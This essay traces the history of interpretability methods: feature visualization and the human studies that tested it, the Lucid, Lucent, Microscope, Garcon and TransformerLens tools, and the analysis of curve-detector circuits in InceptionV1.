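Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and passing the product through the model's own output step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the model is given code with a bug, the list can show that it has detected the bug before it writes anything. The method has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so a longer word such as "blackmail" shows up only as the fragment "black". InceptionV1 has no vocabulary and can output only the names of its photograph categories, which don't include curves.

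## Feature visualization: a method criticised, repaired and mostly left behind

The Circuits group's main tool, feature visualization, was just as hard to move in the other direction, from image models to language models. The idea behind its optimized images comes from neuroscience, where researchers look for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire most strongly, as *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) explains. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues applied it to artificial networks in 2009. In 2015 Google researchers used a related technique to make psychedelic pictures, and the program they released, DeepDream, started what *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) calls a small art movement. The Circuits group relied on the version from the Distill article *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert,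 2017).

### From noise to a picture

Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of training. The program starts with random noise, runs it through the network, and calculates how much a chosen neuron's activation would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers form the gradient. The program then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this process hundreds or thousands of times. In a CNN, it usually sums the activation over all copies of the neuron.

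Without further precautions, this produces an image full of fine-grained static that excites the neuron and means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why. They thought that part of the cause was the layers that shrink the image on its way through the network, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They also saw a close connection with adversarial examples. To get a legible picture, researchers restrict the search:

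x* = the image x that maximizes E[a(τ(x))] − λR(x)

Here a is the neuron's activation and τ is a small random transformation, such as a shift or a rotation. E is the average over many such transformations, R is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses static but also genuine edges. The transformations work against patterns that excite the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. Such a pattern stops working once the program shifts the image, but a shifted ear still excites a neuron that detects ears. The 2017 article also changed how the program stores the image, using a method called Fourier parameterization. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up large shapes to fine ones that make up small details. The program adjusts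 the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that the fine ones don't grow fastest. The image can still contain fine detail, but it changes differently as the program adjusts it and tends to end up clearer.

The published settings suggest how much tuning this took. The program ran for 2,560 steps. At each step it padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

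The researchers' first picture for neuron 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1 contained two eyes and some edges that curved downwards, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then made several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but the fur texture remained. The researchers now guessed that the neuron detected this texture, and checked the guess against photographs that activate the neuron. The photographs broadly confirmed it, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture much like dog fur.

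The transformations that make a visualization legible also make it activate the neuron much less strongly. A tutorial for Lucid, the group's visualization software, gives the value of the objective for another neuron in the same layer, number 476. The value reaches about 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to two pixels, and 1,196 with a full set of transformations.

The group used optimized images rather than relying only on the photographs that activate each neuron most, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought that photographs mix causes with coincidences. If a dog's eye is enough to activate a neuron, the photographs that activate it most will still show whole dogs. The three argued that an optimized image separates what causes the activation from what merely occurs alongside it. They also warned that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory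 understanding.

### Tests with people

For three years, nobody measured whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do, until Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did so in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine images that strongly activate an InceptionV1 neuron and nine that do the opposite, then asked which of two new photographs activates the neuron more. With optimized images, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time. With photographs from the network's image collection, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

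In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Experience with CNNs made no significant difference. The researchers also tested the common suspicion that published visualizations look good because their authors choose the best neurons. Participants did slightly better on hand-picked neurons than on random ones, but the difference was not significant.

One could object that the test unfairly favoured photographs because its questions also used photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably replied that people want to explain how networks behave on natural images. But their test used photographs from the extremes of each neuron's range, so a participant could often succeed by matching a dog to a dog, without knowing which part of the dog mattered. The test therefore did not assess the main advantage claimed for optimized images.

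In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a neuron to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and covered a square patch of each. In one copy they put the patch where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the neuron strongly, so they needed to know which part of the photograph was responsible. The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave different groups different kinds of example.

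Participants who saw optimized images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture did about equally well, and those who saw no examples still got 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only a little better than the public. Optimized images therefore showed no advantage over photographs in identifying causes on this test, although a square of fixed size is a crude way to remove a feature, and a finer test might have found a difference.

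Of these human studies, only the one by Borowski and colleagues came early enough to have influenced Olah's decision to leave vision research. They posted it in October 2020, two months before he left OpenAI, and he had clarified some points for them on Distill's Slack. But it is unlikely to have caused his decision, because it found that feature visualizations helped people, and the group already routinely used the photographs that helped more. Anyone persuaded by the study could have relied more on photographs and continued studying InceptionV1. The causal test came out in June 2021, when Olah was already working on language models.

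### Why text is difficult

A program can follow the gradient by making a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change a token slightly, because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "dog" and "cat". It can smoothly adjust the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but the adjusted numbers usually don't match any token, and replacing them with the nearest real one can lose most of the activation.

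*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites an unsuccessful attempt at feature visualization on the language model BERT from 2018, along with moderate success on smaller models. This is the clearest case of technical obsolescence in the method's history, because the method failed on the kind of model that the field was turning to, and had done so before Olah changed subjects. The failure can't explain why he moved to language models, but it helps to explain why he couldn't simply use the same method on them.

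Thompson and colleagues made the method work by using the gradient only as a guide. Their program starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each. At every position it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help most, and keeps the best 512. It then makes 32 variations of each prompt by swapping one token at a time, runs the model on all of them to see what actually happens, and keeps the winners. It does this 300 times. The objective resembles the one for images:

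L(t) = f(t) − λH(t)

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation on the prompt t, and H(t) measures how improbable the text is, on average, under a language model. Without the second term, the prompts turn into gibberish. Each of the eight prompts has its own value of λ, so the researcher can choose afterwards between fluent prompts and ones that activate the neuron strongly.

They tried this on Pythia-12B, an open language model. One of its neurons responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate it more strongly, and a researcher would be unlikely to find many of these in ordinary text. But the method was erratic, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different starting prompts. Below about 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts, so a single unlucky run could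 have given a quite misleading idea of what activates it.

Researchers studying language models could also use the easier method of running the model on a large body of text and recording the passages that activate each neuron. One pass through the text covers thousands of neurons or features, whereas optimization has to be run separately for each one. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, still describe this kind of search as the standard approach, and feature visualization as underexplored for language models. They suggest that feature visualization could be useful when two features tend to occur together, such as a topic and the language people write about it in, or for studying an unusual part of a model when searching a whole corpus would take too much computation.

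Interest in feature visualization for text has nevertheless grown a little, although the field had already settled on another approach. *ContextBench*, published in 2025, adapts the idea from vision and provides a standard benchmark for comparing methods. According to Cardoso and colleagues, it covers 102 features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their own program searches for text that activates the features of sparse autoencoders. It builds short prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeps several separate families of prompts so that they don't all converge on the same answer, and then refines them by swapping tokens. Each run takes about 80 seconds on one GPU. The program consistently did better than three earlier methods, including the one by Thompson and colleagues.

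### Newer image models

None of this should have stopped people from using the method on newer image models, whose inputs are still pixels. Some are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues visualized the parts of the attention layers that determine what moves between patches, and got high-frequency patterns that looked the same in early and late layers. The feed-forward layers, which correspond to a language model's MLP layers, did give recognisable pictures.

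Ghiasi and colleagues suspected that this happened because each number has to represent more concepts where the model has fewer numbers to use. Their main model uses 3,072 numbers per patch inside the feed-forward layers, but only 768 in most other places. If they are right, this is the problem of polysemantic neurons again, and it isn't specific to transformers or to this method.

In one example from layer 5, the optimized image looked like gravel. The photograph that most activated the feature showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the feature was active on the gravel, not the lizard. The researchers applied the method to 38 models and found the same progression as in CNNs, from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones.

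Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) were not convinced by the recipe. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they pointed out that one of its steps adds a lot of random noise to the image. They thought this amounted to searching at random for images that happen to work, and when they reduced the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again. The photograph still supports the gravel picture, but their result raises doubts about whether the gradient, rather than random search, produces such images.

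In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues looked for the cause of the trouble in the Fourier parameterization. They used the 2017 method to make pictures for every category a ViT can recognise, then compared the strengths of their component waves with those in ordinary photographs. The pictures had far too much energy in the fine waves. The 2017 method boosts the broad waves to prevent this, but in a deep enough network the fine ones still become too strong.

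Their solution, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mostly by phase. MACO writes the image's waves as

z = r·e^(iφ)

and fixes the magnitudes r at their average over a large set of photographs. The program can change only the phases φ. It can no longer produce static by making the fine waves stronger, so it needs no penalty and only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

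Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on six other image classifiers. When the pictures were generated from a ViT, the classifiers recognised the intended category in 48% to 84% of MACO's pictures, depending on the classifier, compared with 25% to 62% of those made with the 2017 method. The researchers also gave 174 people a test with partly covered photographs, similar to the one from 2021. MACO's pictures helped participants significantly more than the older ones, which were not significantly better than no pictures.

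This is a real improvement, but the test had no group that saw photographs, so it didn't show whether MACO beats the baseline that had outperformed its predecessor. Fel and colleagues also cautioned that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, a method that constrains images to look natural may hide it.

The older method failed on newer models, which is consistent with technical obsolescence, but it may have gone unrepaired for so long because it got little attention. Fel and colleagues report that earlier methods already had trouble with residual networks, which are older than the 2017 article, so the weakness existed before the Circuits group broke up. Their repair, MACO, is a simple change that halves the number of values to optimize and runs for only 256 steps. Somebody would probably have found it sooner if more people had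 been working on the problem.

Better pictures may not be enough, however, if the neurons themselves are harder to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test of choosing between two photographs with nine models and more than 1,900 online participants. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and the newest designs did slightly worse.

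Optimized images were less helpful than photographs in every model for which the researchers made them. They left out the ViTs because of their doubts about the noise. The usual settings had been tuned for InceptionV1 and didn't suit other networks, so to be fair to the method, the researchers adjusted them for each neuron separately, which could take up to 90 minutes for one set of pictures. They also made the task harder in two models by choosing photographs from slightly inside the extremes of a neuron's range. Accuracy with optimized images then fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs dropped sharply too. People learned about a neuron's strongest reactions from both kinds of example, but rather little about the rest of its behaviour.

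### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues went further in *Don't trust your eyes* (June 2023), showing that a visualization can be completely wrong. They took a neuron from the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and another neuron that responds to doughnuts, and built a new neuron that behaves like the feather neuron but whose visualization shows a doughnut.

Their trick depends on a small classifier, E, which they trained to tell photographs from the images that arise during feature visualization. This is easy, because the optimization starts from noise and never looks much like a photograph. E gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. In simplified form, with k a very large number, the rest of the circuit is

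B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

On a photograph, kE outweighs D, so B is zero and A equals F. On a synthetic image, C is zero and A equals D. The visualization program works only with synthetic images, so it always optimizes for D, the doughnut neuron. Geirhos and colleagues rearranged the visualizations for the whole last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make a neuron's visualization show the Mona Lisa. In a different network, they did without the classifier. They instead added units that are inactive on photographs and respond only to the much stronger activations that optimized images produce. All 512 neurons in one layer then produced nearly the same visualization.

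This happens only if someone tampers with the network. That risk matters if a company wants to hide something from an outside inspector, but the Circuits group had no reason to fear sabotage by InceptionV1's developers. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined the unaltered network. They made a picture for each category, such as cats, and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for the cat picture were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for pizza photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

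This is more troubling for circuits research than the doughnut, because a circuit is a claim about the path from input to output. If a synthetic image of a cat activates the cat neuron by a different route from a photograph of a cat, it is poor evidence about the route the photograph takes. But the test covered only neurons in the last layer, and the Circuits group mostly studied earlier layers. The group had also checked some of its interpretations by other means, such as building curve detectors by hand.

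Feature visualization finds the input that gives a function its highest value, and sometimes the one that gives it its lowest. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing these two inputs and their values cannot guarantee better predictions for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint between the two values. For any such function, there is another with the same extremes that behaves quite differently in between. The problem remains even for a simple weighted sum of two or more inputs.

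The proof rules out only a guarantee. A person looking at a picture of fur also knows what dogs look like and what the network was trained to do, and Borowski's participants did much better than chance with the same kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues still recommended the method for exploring a network and coming up with ideas, though not for confirming them, and advised combining it with photographs and other techniques, as Olah had done. Their critique came two and a half years after Olah left OpenAI, so at most it discouraged people from taking the method up again.

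### What vision researchers used by 2025

Some researchers did take up feature visualization. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied it to both CNNs and ViTs and also used it to make adversarial examples. They contrast their work on intermediate layers with earlier efforts that mostly visualized the output layer of CNNs. But the 2017 article had already shown pictures from layers throughout InceptionV1, and Ghiasi and colleagues had visualized intermediate layers of ViTs.

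*From Colors to Classes*, a 2025 study of the concepts that ViTs learn in each layer, still found very few earlier studies to build on. It found colours and patterns in early layers and objects in late ones, much as Ghiasi and colleagues had done with optimized images. It also described ViTs as increasingly important, so the shortage of research on them looks more like a lack of attention than a loss of relevance.

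Other researchers studying circuits in vision models used photographs, and found new ways to deal with the weakness that had led Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to prefer optimization. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) illustrates each neuron with a photograph cropped to the region that activates it, with the less active parts darkened. A reader can see that a neuron responds to a dog's ear, for example, but not whether it responds to the ear's shape or its fur. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on ViTs and found that whole photographs revealed little about features in early layers, which may be active on a single patch. It showed only the most active patches instead, an idea taken from research on language models, where researchers look at the most active tokens.

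## Lucid and OpenAI Microscope: what happened to the software

The Circuits group had made its main tools public, including Lucid, its code for making feature visualizations, and Microscope, OpenAI's website of ready-made ones. By the end of 2022, Lucid's tutorials no longer ran on the free service that its developers had written them for. This had little to do with the weaknesses that Borowski, Geirhos and others found in feature visualization as a method.

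### What the tools made easier

Google released Lucid together with an article on the building blocks of interpretability, as Packt Hub reported. Olah and Satyanarayan announced the work on 6 March 2018. A user typed the name of a neuron, such as mixed4a:476, and Lucid ran the optimization and displayed the resulting picture. Its tutorials were notebooks, which combine explanations with runnable code. They opened in Colab, which runs code on Google's computers, so a student needed only a web browser.

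A modified copy of Lucid on GitHub describes 19 of the notebooks. Some pictured single neurons, some showed how neurons interact, and others calculated how much the detectors at each position in a photograph had affected the network's output. Lucid also offered 27 vision models through the same set of commands, which made it easy to try an experiment on several networks.

*Lucid*'s developers called it research code in its accompanying notes and warned that its volunteer maintainers could not offer much technical support. They also said it was not an official Google product, although its code was in the GitHub account of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks.

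Microscope followed in April 2020. According to InfoQ (2020), it covered eight vision models and showed each network as a graph of connected layers. For the neurons in a layer, it had optimized images, the photographs that activate them most, and plots of their responses to families of synthetic images. (OpenAI's own announcement gives the number of models as eight in one place and nine in another.)

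OpenAI had generated all of Microscope's visualizations with Lucid, so users could have made them themselves, but Microscope saved them time. OpenAI wrote that it cut the time needed to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds, and that this had been essential for finding unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. Microscope saved even more time on a whole network, since visualizing one systematically could take hundreds of hours on a GPU, or more than a week for a student with only one.

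Every neuron on the site also had its own link. If a researcher claimed that a neuron detected cars, colleagues elsewhere could open its page and judge for themselves. The link also showed which network the researcher meant, since five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. In a passage quoted by The Next Web (2020), the site's developers said they thought its main value was providing "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparisons.

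The group built a third tool, a weight explorer, into one of its Distill articles, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*. Clicking on a neuron showed its weights to the 50 neurons it was most strongly connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. Readers could use it to look up neurons beyond the article's examples and check whether those examples were cherry-picked.

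### From first release to archive

- 25 January 2018: Lucid's repository, the online folder that holds its code, opens on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software.
- 20 December 2018: Version 0.3.8 comes out. It is the sixteenth on a list kept by Safety CLI, which checks software for security problems.
- 19 March 2021: Version 0.3.10 adds CLIP. In release notes copied by SourceForge (2021), the developer calls it the "first release in a while". It is also the last.
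- 11 August 2022: Colab drops support for TensorFlow 1, according to Google's *Release notes*.
- 6 December 2022: Colab moves to version 3.8 of the programming language Python.
- 6 February 2023: Lucid's repository receives its last update.
- By January 2025: Lucid's owners have archived the repository, which makes it read-only.

The February 2023 update was probably minor. *lucid*, a page on the library's health by the security company Snyk, puts the last code change at about the same time as the last release. It also lists 76 unresolved issues and nine pending code changes.

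The two-year gap between releases covers most of the Circuits thread, when the group was using Lucid heavily and could take the latest code straight from the repository. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of decline than it seems. The next release was mainly meant to check that the system for publishing new versions still worked, so at least one developer was preparing for more releases.

### TensorFlow, changes of job and falling demand

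Lucid worked only with TensorFlow 1. Colab used TensorFlow 2 by default, but users could switch back by adding one line to a notebook until Google removed that option in August 2022. Someone in the TensorFlow forum thread *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab* suggested installing the old version manually. This couldn't help Lucid's users for long, because Lucid's package requires Python 3.7 and Colab switched to a newer version that December.

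By August 2025 Colab was on Python 3.12, so the original notebooks don't run there as written. Lucid is still available in 2026 from PyPI, the public Python package repository. Users can run it on their own computers by installing an old version of Python, but the notebooks were meant to spare beginners that setup.

The notebooks broke when TensorFlow 1 support ended, but that doesn't explain why they stayed broken. An outside developer made the modified copy of Lucid on GitHub, which runs on TensorFlow 2, because Colab had dropped the older version, so the official maintainers could also have updated Lucid or adopted the outsider's changes.

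One likely reason Lucid's developers didn't repair it is that they had changed jobs. Lucid's repository stayed in TensorFlow's account after Olah left Google. According to Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI made its own copy in February 2019 and never changed it, though the company wrote a year later that it was helping to maintain the original. By August 2022, both Olah and OpenAI's interpretability researchers had turned to language models. The people who knew Lucid best probably no longer needed it, and as volunteers they had no obligation to repair it.

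The evidence about demand is weaker. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* gives 505 downloads of Lucid for one month in the spring of 2024, and by September 2025 Ecosyste.ms counted 398 a month. Some of these downloads come from automated systems rather than people. Both times, 126 other projects depended on Lucid. Demand was therefore low by then, but both download figures date from after Lucid's notebooks stopped working in Colab. The breakage may have driven users away, and these figures can't show whether demand had fallen before it.

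Microscope's images, and the links to them in older articles, work only as long as OpenAI hosts the site. The images are already rendered, so they don't depend on a version of TensorFlow. Someone outside OpenAI has built a smaller version for InceptionV1 on Hugging Face. Its pages, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, show an optimized image for a neuron and the ten photographs that activate it most, each with a crop of the region responsible. An individual can therefore recreate this kind of site for one network, but doing so doesn't repair links to the original.

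### Lucent, the PyTorch version

If TensorFlow had been Lucid's only problem, moving the code to other software should have solved it. Swee Kiat Lim, one of the Circuits thread's nine authors, tried this early by adapting Lucid for PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival, under the name Lucent. The project was not affiliated with OpenAI's team, although its developers wrote that they would love it to be.

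The repository dates from 9 May 2020, and piwheels lists the first release of *torch-lucent* on 21 May. Rebuilding the core was evidently not very hard. A user could again name a neuron and get a picture. The developers published seven notebooks, including recreated ones on neuron interactions and artistic style transfer, but left out most of Lucid's tools for tracing which detectors had influenced an answer. Those tools would have been more useful than style transfer for studying circuits.

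Lucent had nine releases in its first year and none after 1 May 2021. Ecosyste.ms counts 154 changes to its code by eight people, one of whom made about 86% of them. Lucent's documentation credits Tom Lieberum with further development and describes the project as active. The introductory tutorial and a graphical interface for beginners remained unfinished. The repository received an update as late as March 2025, but its developers still described the software as "pre-alpha", a stage before the first test version.

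Lucent eventually broke as well. The developer of another copy on GitHub wrote that the original seemed to be abandoned and no longer worked in Colab, apparently because of newer versions of PyTorch and of an image-processing library called Kornia. This developer wanted to repair Lucent and simplify it for teaching students. Using PyTorch therefore kept Lucent working for a few more years at most, because it still needed repairs as the libraries it relied on changed.

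A researcher working on vision models made a separate copy of Lucent, also on GitHub, with different fixes. One corrected the calculation Lucent used to optimize an image for a combination of neurons, which by default did not match Lucid's. Another made it possible to visualize a single branch of one of InceptionV1's modules. A maintainer would normally check such fixes and add them to the main version so that other users don't run into the same problems, but these stayed scattered across several copies.

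### Garcon and TransformerLens

Anthropic's interpretability team had paid staff and the company's computing systems to support its software. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal tool for looking inside language models too large for a single GPU. A researcher starts a copy of the model on a server and connects to it from a notebook. The researcher can then attach code to named points in the model, which are then called probes, to read or replace the activations there. For example, setting a neuron's activation to zero shows how the model behaves without that neuron.

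Garcon also served some of the same purposes as Microscope. The team used it to run up to millions of passages through a model while keeping a running list of the ten strongest activations for each neuron. Keeping this list on the server was orders of magnitude faster than sending all the activations back to the researcher.

Garcon was only around 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing infrastructure. By December 2021 the team was using it for essentially all its interpretability work, and other teams had adopted it too. Elhage and colleagues offered to talk to other laboratories about building something similar, but they did not release the code. Outsiders therefore couldn't run Garcon, which made it less useful to them in that respect than the neglected Lucid.

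Neel Nanda ran into this problem after leaving Anthropic to do independent research. Plenty of public software existed for training and using language models, but very little for studying their internals, and in a note on TransformerLens Nanda recalls being "extremely frustrated" by this. Nanda wrote TransformerLens to fill the gap and modelled its core features on Garcon. The library lets a user record any activation inside a language model and edit it while the model runs. (Researchers later built a comparable toolkit, Prisma, for vision transformers.)

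TransformerLens soon attracted contributors. The notes for an early release, 1.2.2, reproduced in Safety CLI's *What's Changed*, include thanks to 13 people. Two of them, Joseph Bloom and Bryce Meyer, later ran the project. Bloom is listed as the maintainer in an older description preserved by Ecosyste.ms, and in spring 2024 Bloom asked Meyer to take over.

Meyer was a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience and no research background. Meyer explains in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many proposed changes had been waiting a long time for an answer, so TransformerLens was starting to show the same signs of neglect as Lucid. Working part time, Meyer dealt with all of them in the first month and merged about 30, from around 20 people. Because earlier updates had sometimes broken users' programs, Meyer promised that code written for version 2.0 would keep working in all later 2.x versions.

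By 2026 TransformerLens had reached version 3 and had two maintainers, Meyer and Jonah Larson. It supported more than 9,000 language models, whereas Lucid's collection had stopped growing soon after reaching 27 vision models. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because many language models share a design, so TransformerLens can load them with the same code. Developers still had to write that code and keep it working as new designs appeared.

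Snyk counted 40 contributors to Lucid and rated its community "sustainable" on that basis, while listing the project as inactive. TransformerLens survived its founder's withdrawal because people who still used it took over. Nobody did the same for Lucid's official repository, and potential successors were moving to other subjects. Lieberum, for example, who had continued Lim's work on Lucent, co-authored one of the first papers to use TransformerLens.

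Language-model researchers also got shared visualisations of a model's internals, much as vision researchers had from Microscope. Anthropic later released a library for tracing circuits in language models and put some of the resulting diagrams on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring such models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, both participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the library with guidance from the company's researchers. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for new circuits in diagrams it had not yet analysed, as OpenAI had once done with the neurons in Microscope.

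## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: a project set aside and resumed with sparse autoencoders

With these tools, the group worked out the curve-detecting circuit more fully than any other. In mid-2018 Olah noticed that a set of neurons in InceptionV1 respond to the same kind of curve at different angles. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) recall in *Curve Detectors* that they expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them. The work led to two articles and a hand-built copy of the circuit, and then stopped. More than three years later, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) studied the same neurons with a sparse autoencoder and found detectors the group had missed.

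### Ten neurons in layer 3b

The researchers chose curves because they hoped to convince some colleagues who doubted that the neurons inside a network stand for anything a person could name. Most accepted that the first layer of a vision model usually contains simple edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the curve neurons are close enough to the pixels for someone to trace every connection back to the image.

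InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers. The cleanest are ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and its response weakens as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Brightness, texture and colour have little effect.

The group studied one of the ten, 3b:379, in most detail. Feature visualization always gave pictures of curves for it, even when the program was rewarding variety. But many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. The researchers ruled this out by calculating what each neuron in the previous layer had contributed. Before the cut-off at zero, a neuron's activation is a plain weighted sum, so the contribution of an earlier neuron i is just its activation times the weight:

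contribution of neuron i = wᵢxᵢ

When they turned these contributions into pictures, the pictures showed that the curves in the photographs were responsible.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation. However, strong activations are very rare, and most of the time the neuron is inactive or nearly so. When the researchers weighted each activation by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

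That leaves a lot of activity on images that a person looking for curves did not label as curves. The researchers blamed part of it on labelling errors. After hundreds of images, Cammarata was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions, and the pictures of contributions showed curves that had not been labelled. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves their claim that the neuron has no important second function less certain than their claim that it detects curves.

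Drawn curves gave a more controlled test, because the researchers could set the orientation and radius. The best drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. To check that the neuron wasn't responding to any shape with the right orientation, they also drew two straight lines meeting at an angle, then rounded the corner step by step. The neuron responded more strongly as the corner became rounder. The test also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a drawing could change the activation by several standard deviations.

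Finally, the group compared all ten neurons. As a curve rotates, one detector's response fades and the next one's rises. But the orientations they detect are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the other. The researchers thought this was partly because the layer also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps.

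### From the weights to a hand-built copy

These tests established what the neurons respond to, and the group then used the weights to find out how. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the last step, in which curve detectors in one layer feed those in the next. An early detector excites the later detector for the same orientation, at positions along the curve, and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation. A later detector therefore responds strongly when the earlier layer detects several pieces of curve that line up into a longer one.

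The earlier steps work the same way. Filters that respond to simple edges feed detectors for short lines, and these feed detectors for longer lines and small curves. At each stage, the detector for a shape has positive weights from detectors for the simpler shapes along its outline.

A curve detector for another orientation has nearly the same weights, rotated. If W(a→b) is the weight from neuron a to neuron b, and T replaces each neuron with its rotated counterpart and turns the positions to match, then

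W(a→b) ≈ W(T(a)→T(b))

Olah and colleagues call this equivariance and compare it to finding that a programmer has pasted the same function into a program many times, so that understanding one copy is enough to understand them all.

In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that this had simplified the curve circuit about 50 times. Since the circuit has about 50,000 parameters, the researchers had roughly

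50,000 ÷ 50 = 1,000

different numbers to understand, which one person can go through. Ten rotated copies would reduce the work only about tenfold, so the factor of 50 presumably also reflects repetition in earlier layers, where some families of edge and line detectors are larger.

The saving is harder to repeat elsewhere. The whole circuit makes up less than 1% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million parameters. Rotated copies are common in the early layers, but in the middle layers mirror-image pairs replace them, such as dogs' snouts pointing left and right, and a pair can at best halve the work. Olah and colleagues also warned that researchers must first search through neurons to find each family, and that one member may be wired differently from the others.

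To check that they understood the algorithm, the group wrote it by hand. Olah built the first version and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. They started with every weight in a network at zero, then set the weights according to their account of how edges become lines and lines become curves. When they tested the result with drawn curves, the handwritten neurons behaved much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colour and texture less well. Olah said in the interview that when the handwritten curve neurons were put into InceptionV1 in place of the originals, the network mostly recovered its original performance.

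This is a much harder test than finding a plausible label for a neuron, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced neurons that didn't work. Olah and colleagues got further support from a network whose design forced half of its neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies. They made no effort to tune it and its accuracy was very low, but it learned the same families of curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur that they had found by inspecting InceptionV1.

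### What was unfinished in 2021

The group planned three articles on curve detectors. The first covered their behaviour and the second their circuits. The third was going to compare them across models, but it is not among the nine articles of the Circuits thread. The comparison would have been useful because the group's claim that different networks learn the same circuits depended largely on anecdotes.

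Some smaller puzzles also remained. Curve detectors respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the spokes of a wheel. The researchers called this "combing" and suggested several explanations, but none was clearly better than the others. They also hadn't established whether a double curve detector was one feature or two features sharing a neuron.

That last question was one instance of the much larger problem of polysemantic neurons. Researchers can interpret a weight only if they know what the neurons at both ends represent. The ten curve detectors met this condition unusually well, and Olah and colleagues chose the cleanest of them for their diagrams. Other neurons did not, even in the early layers. For example, the group could not assign neuron 44 in the second layer to any category. The success with curves is therefore weak evidence that the same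 method could have explained the whole network.

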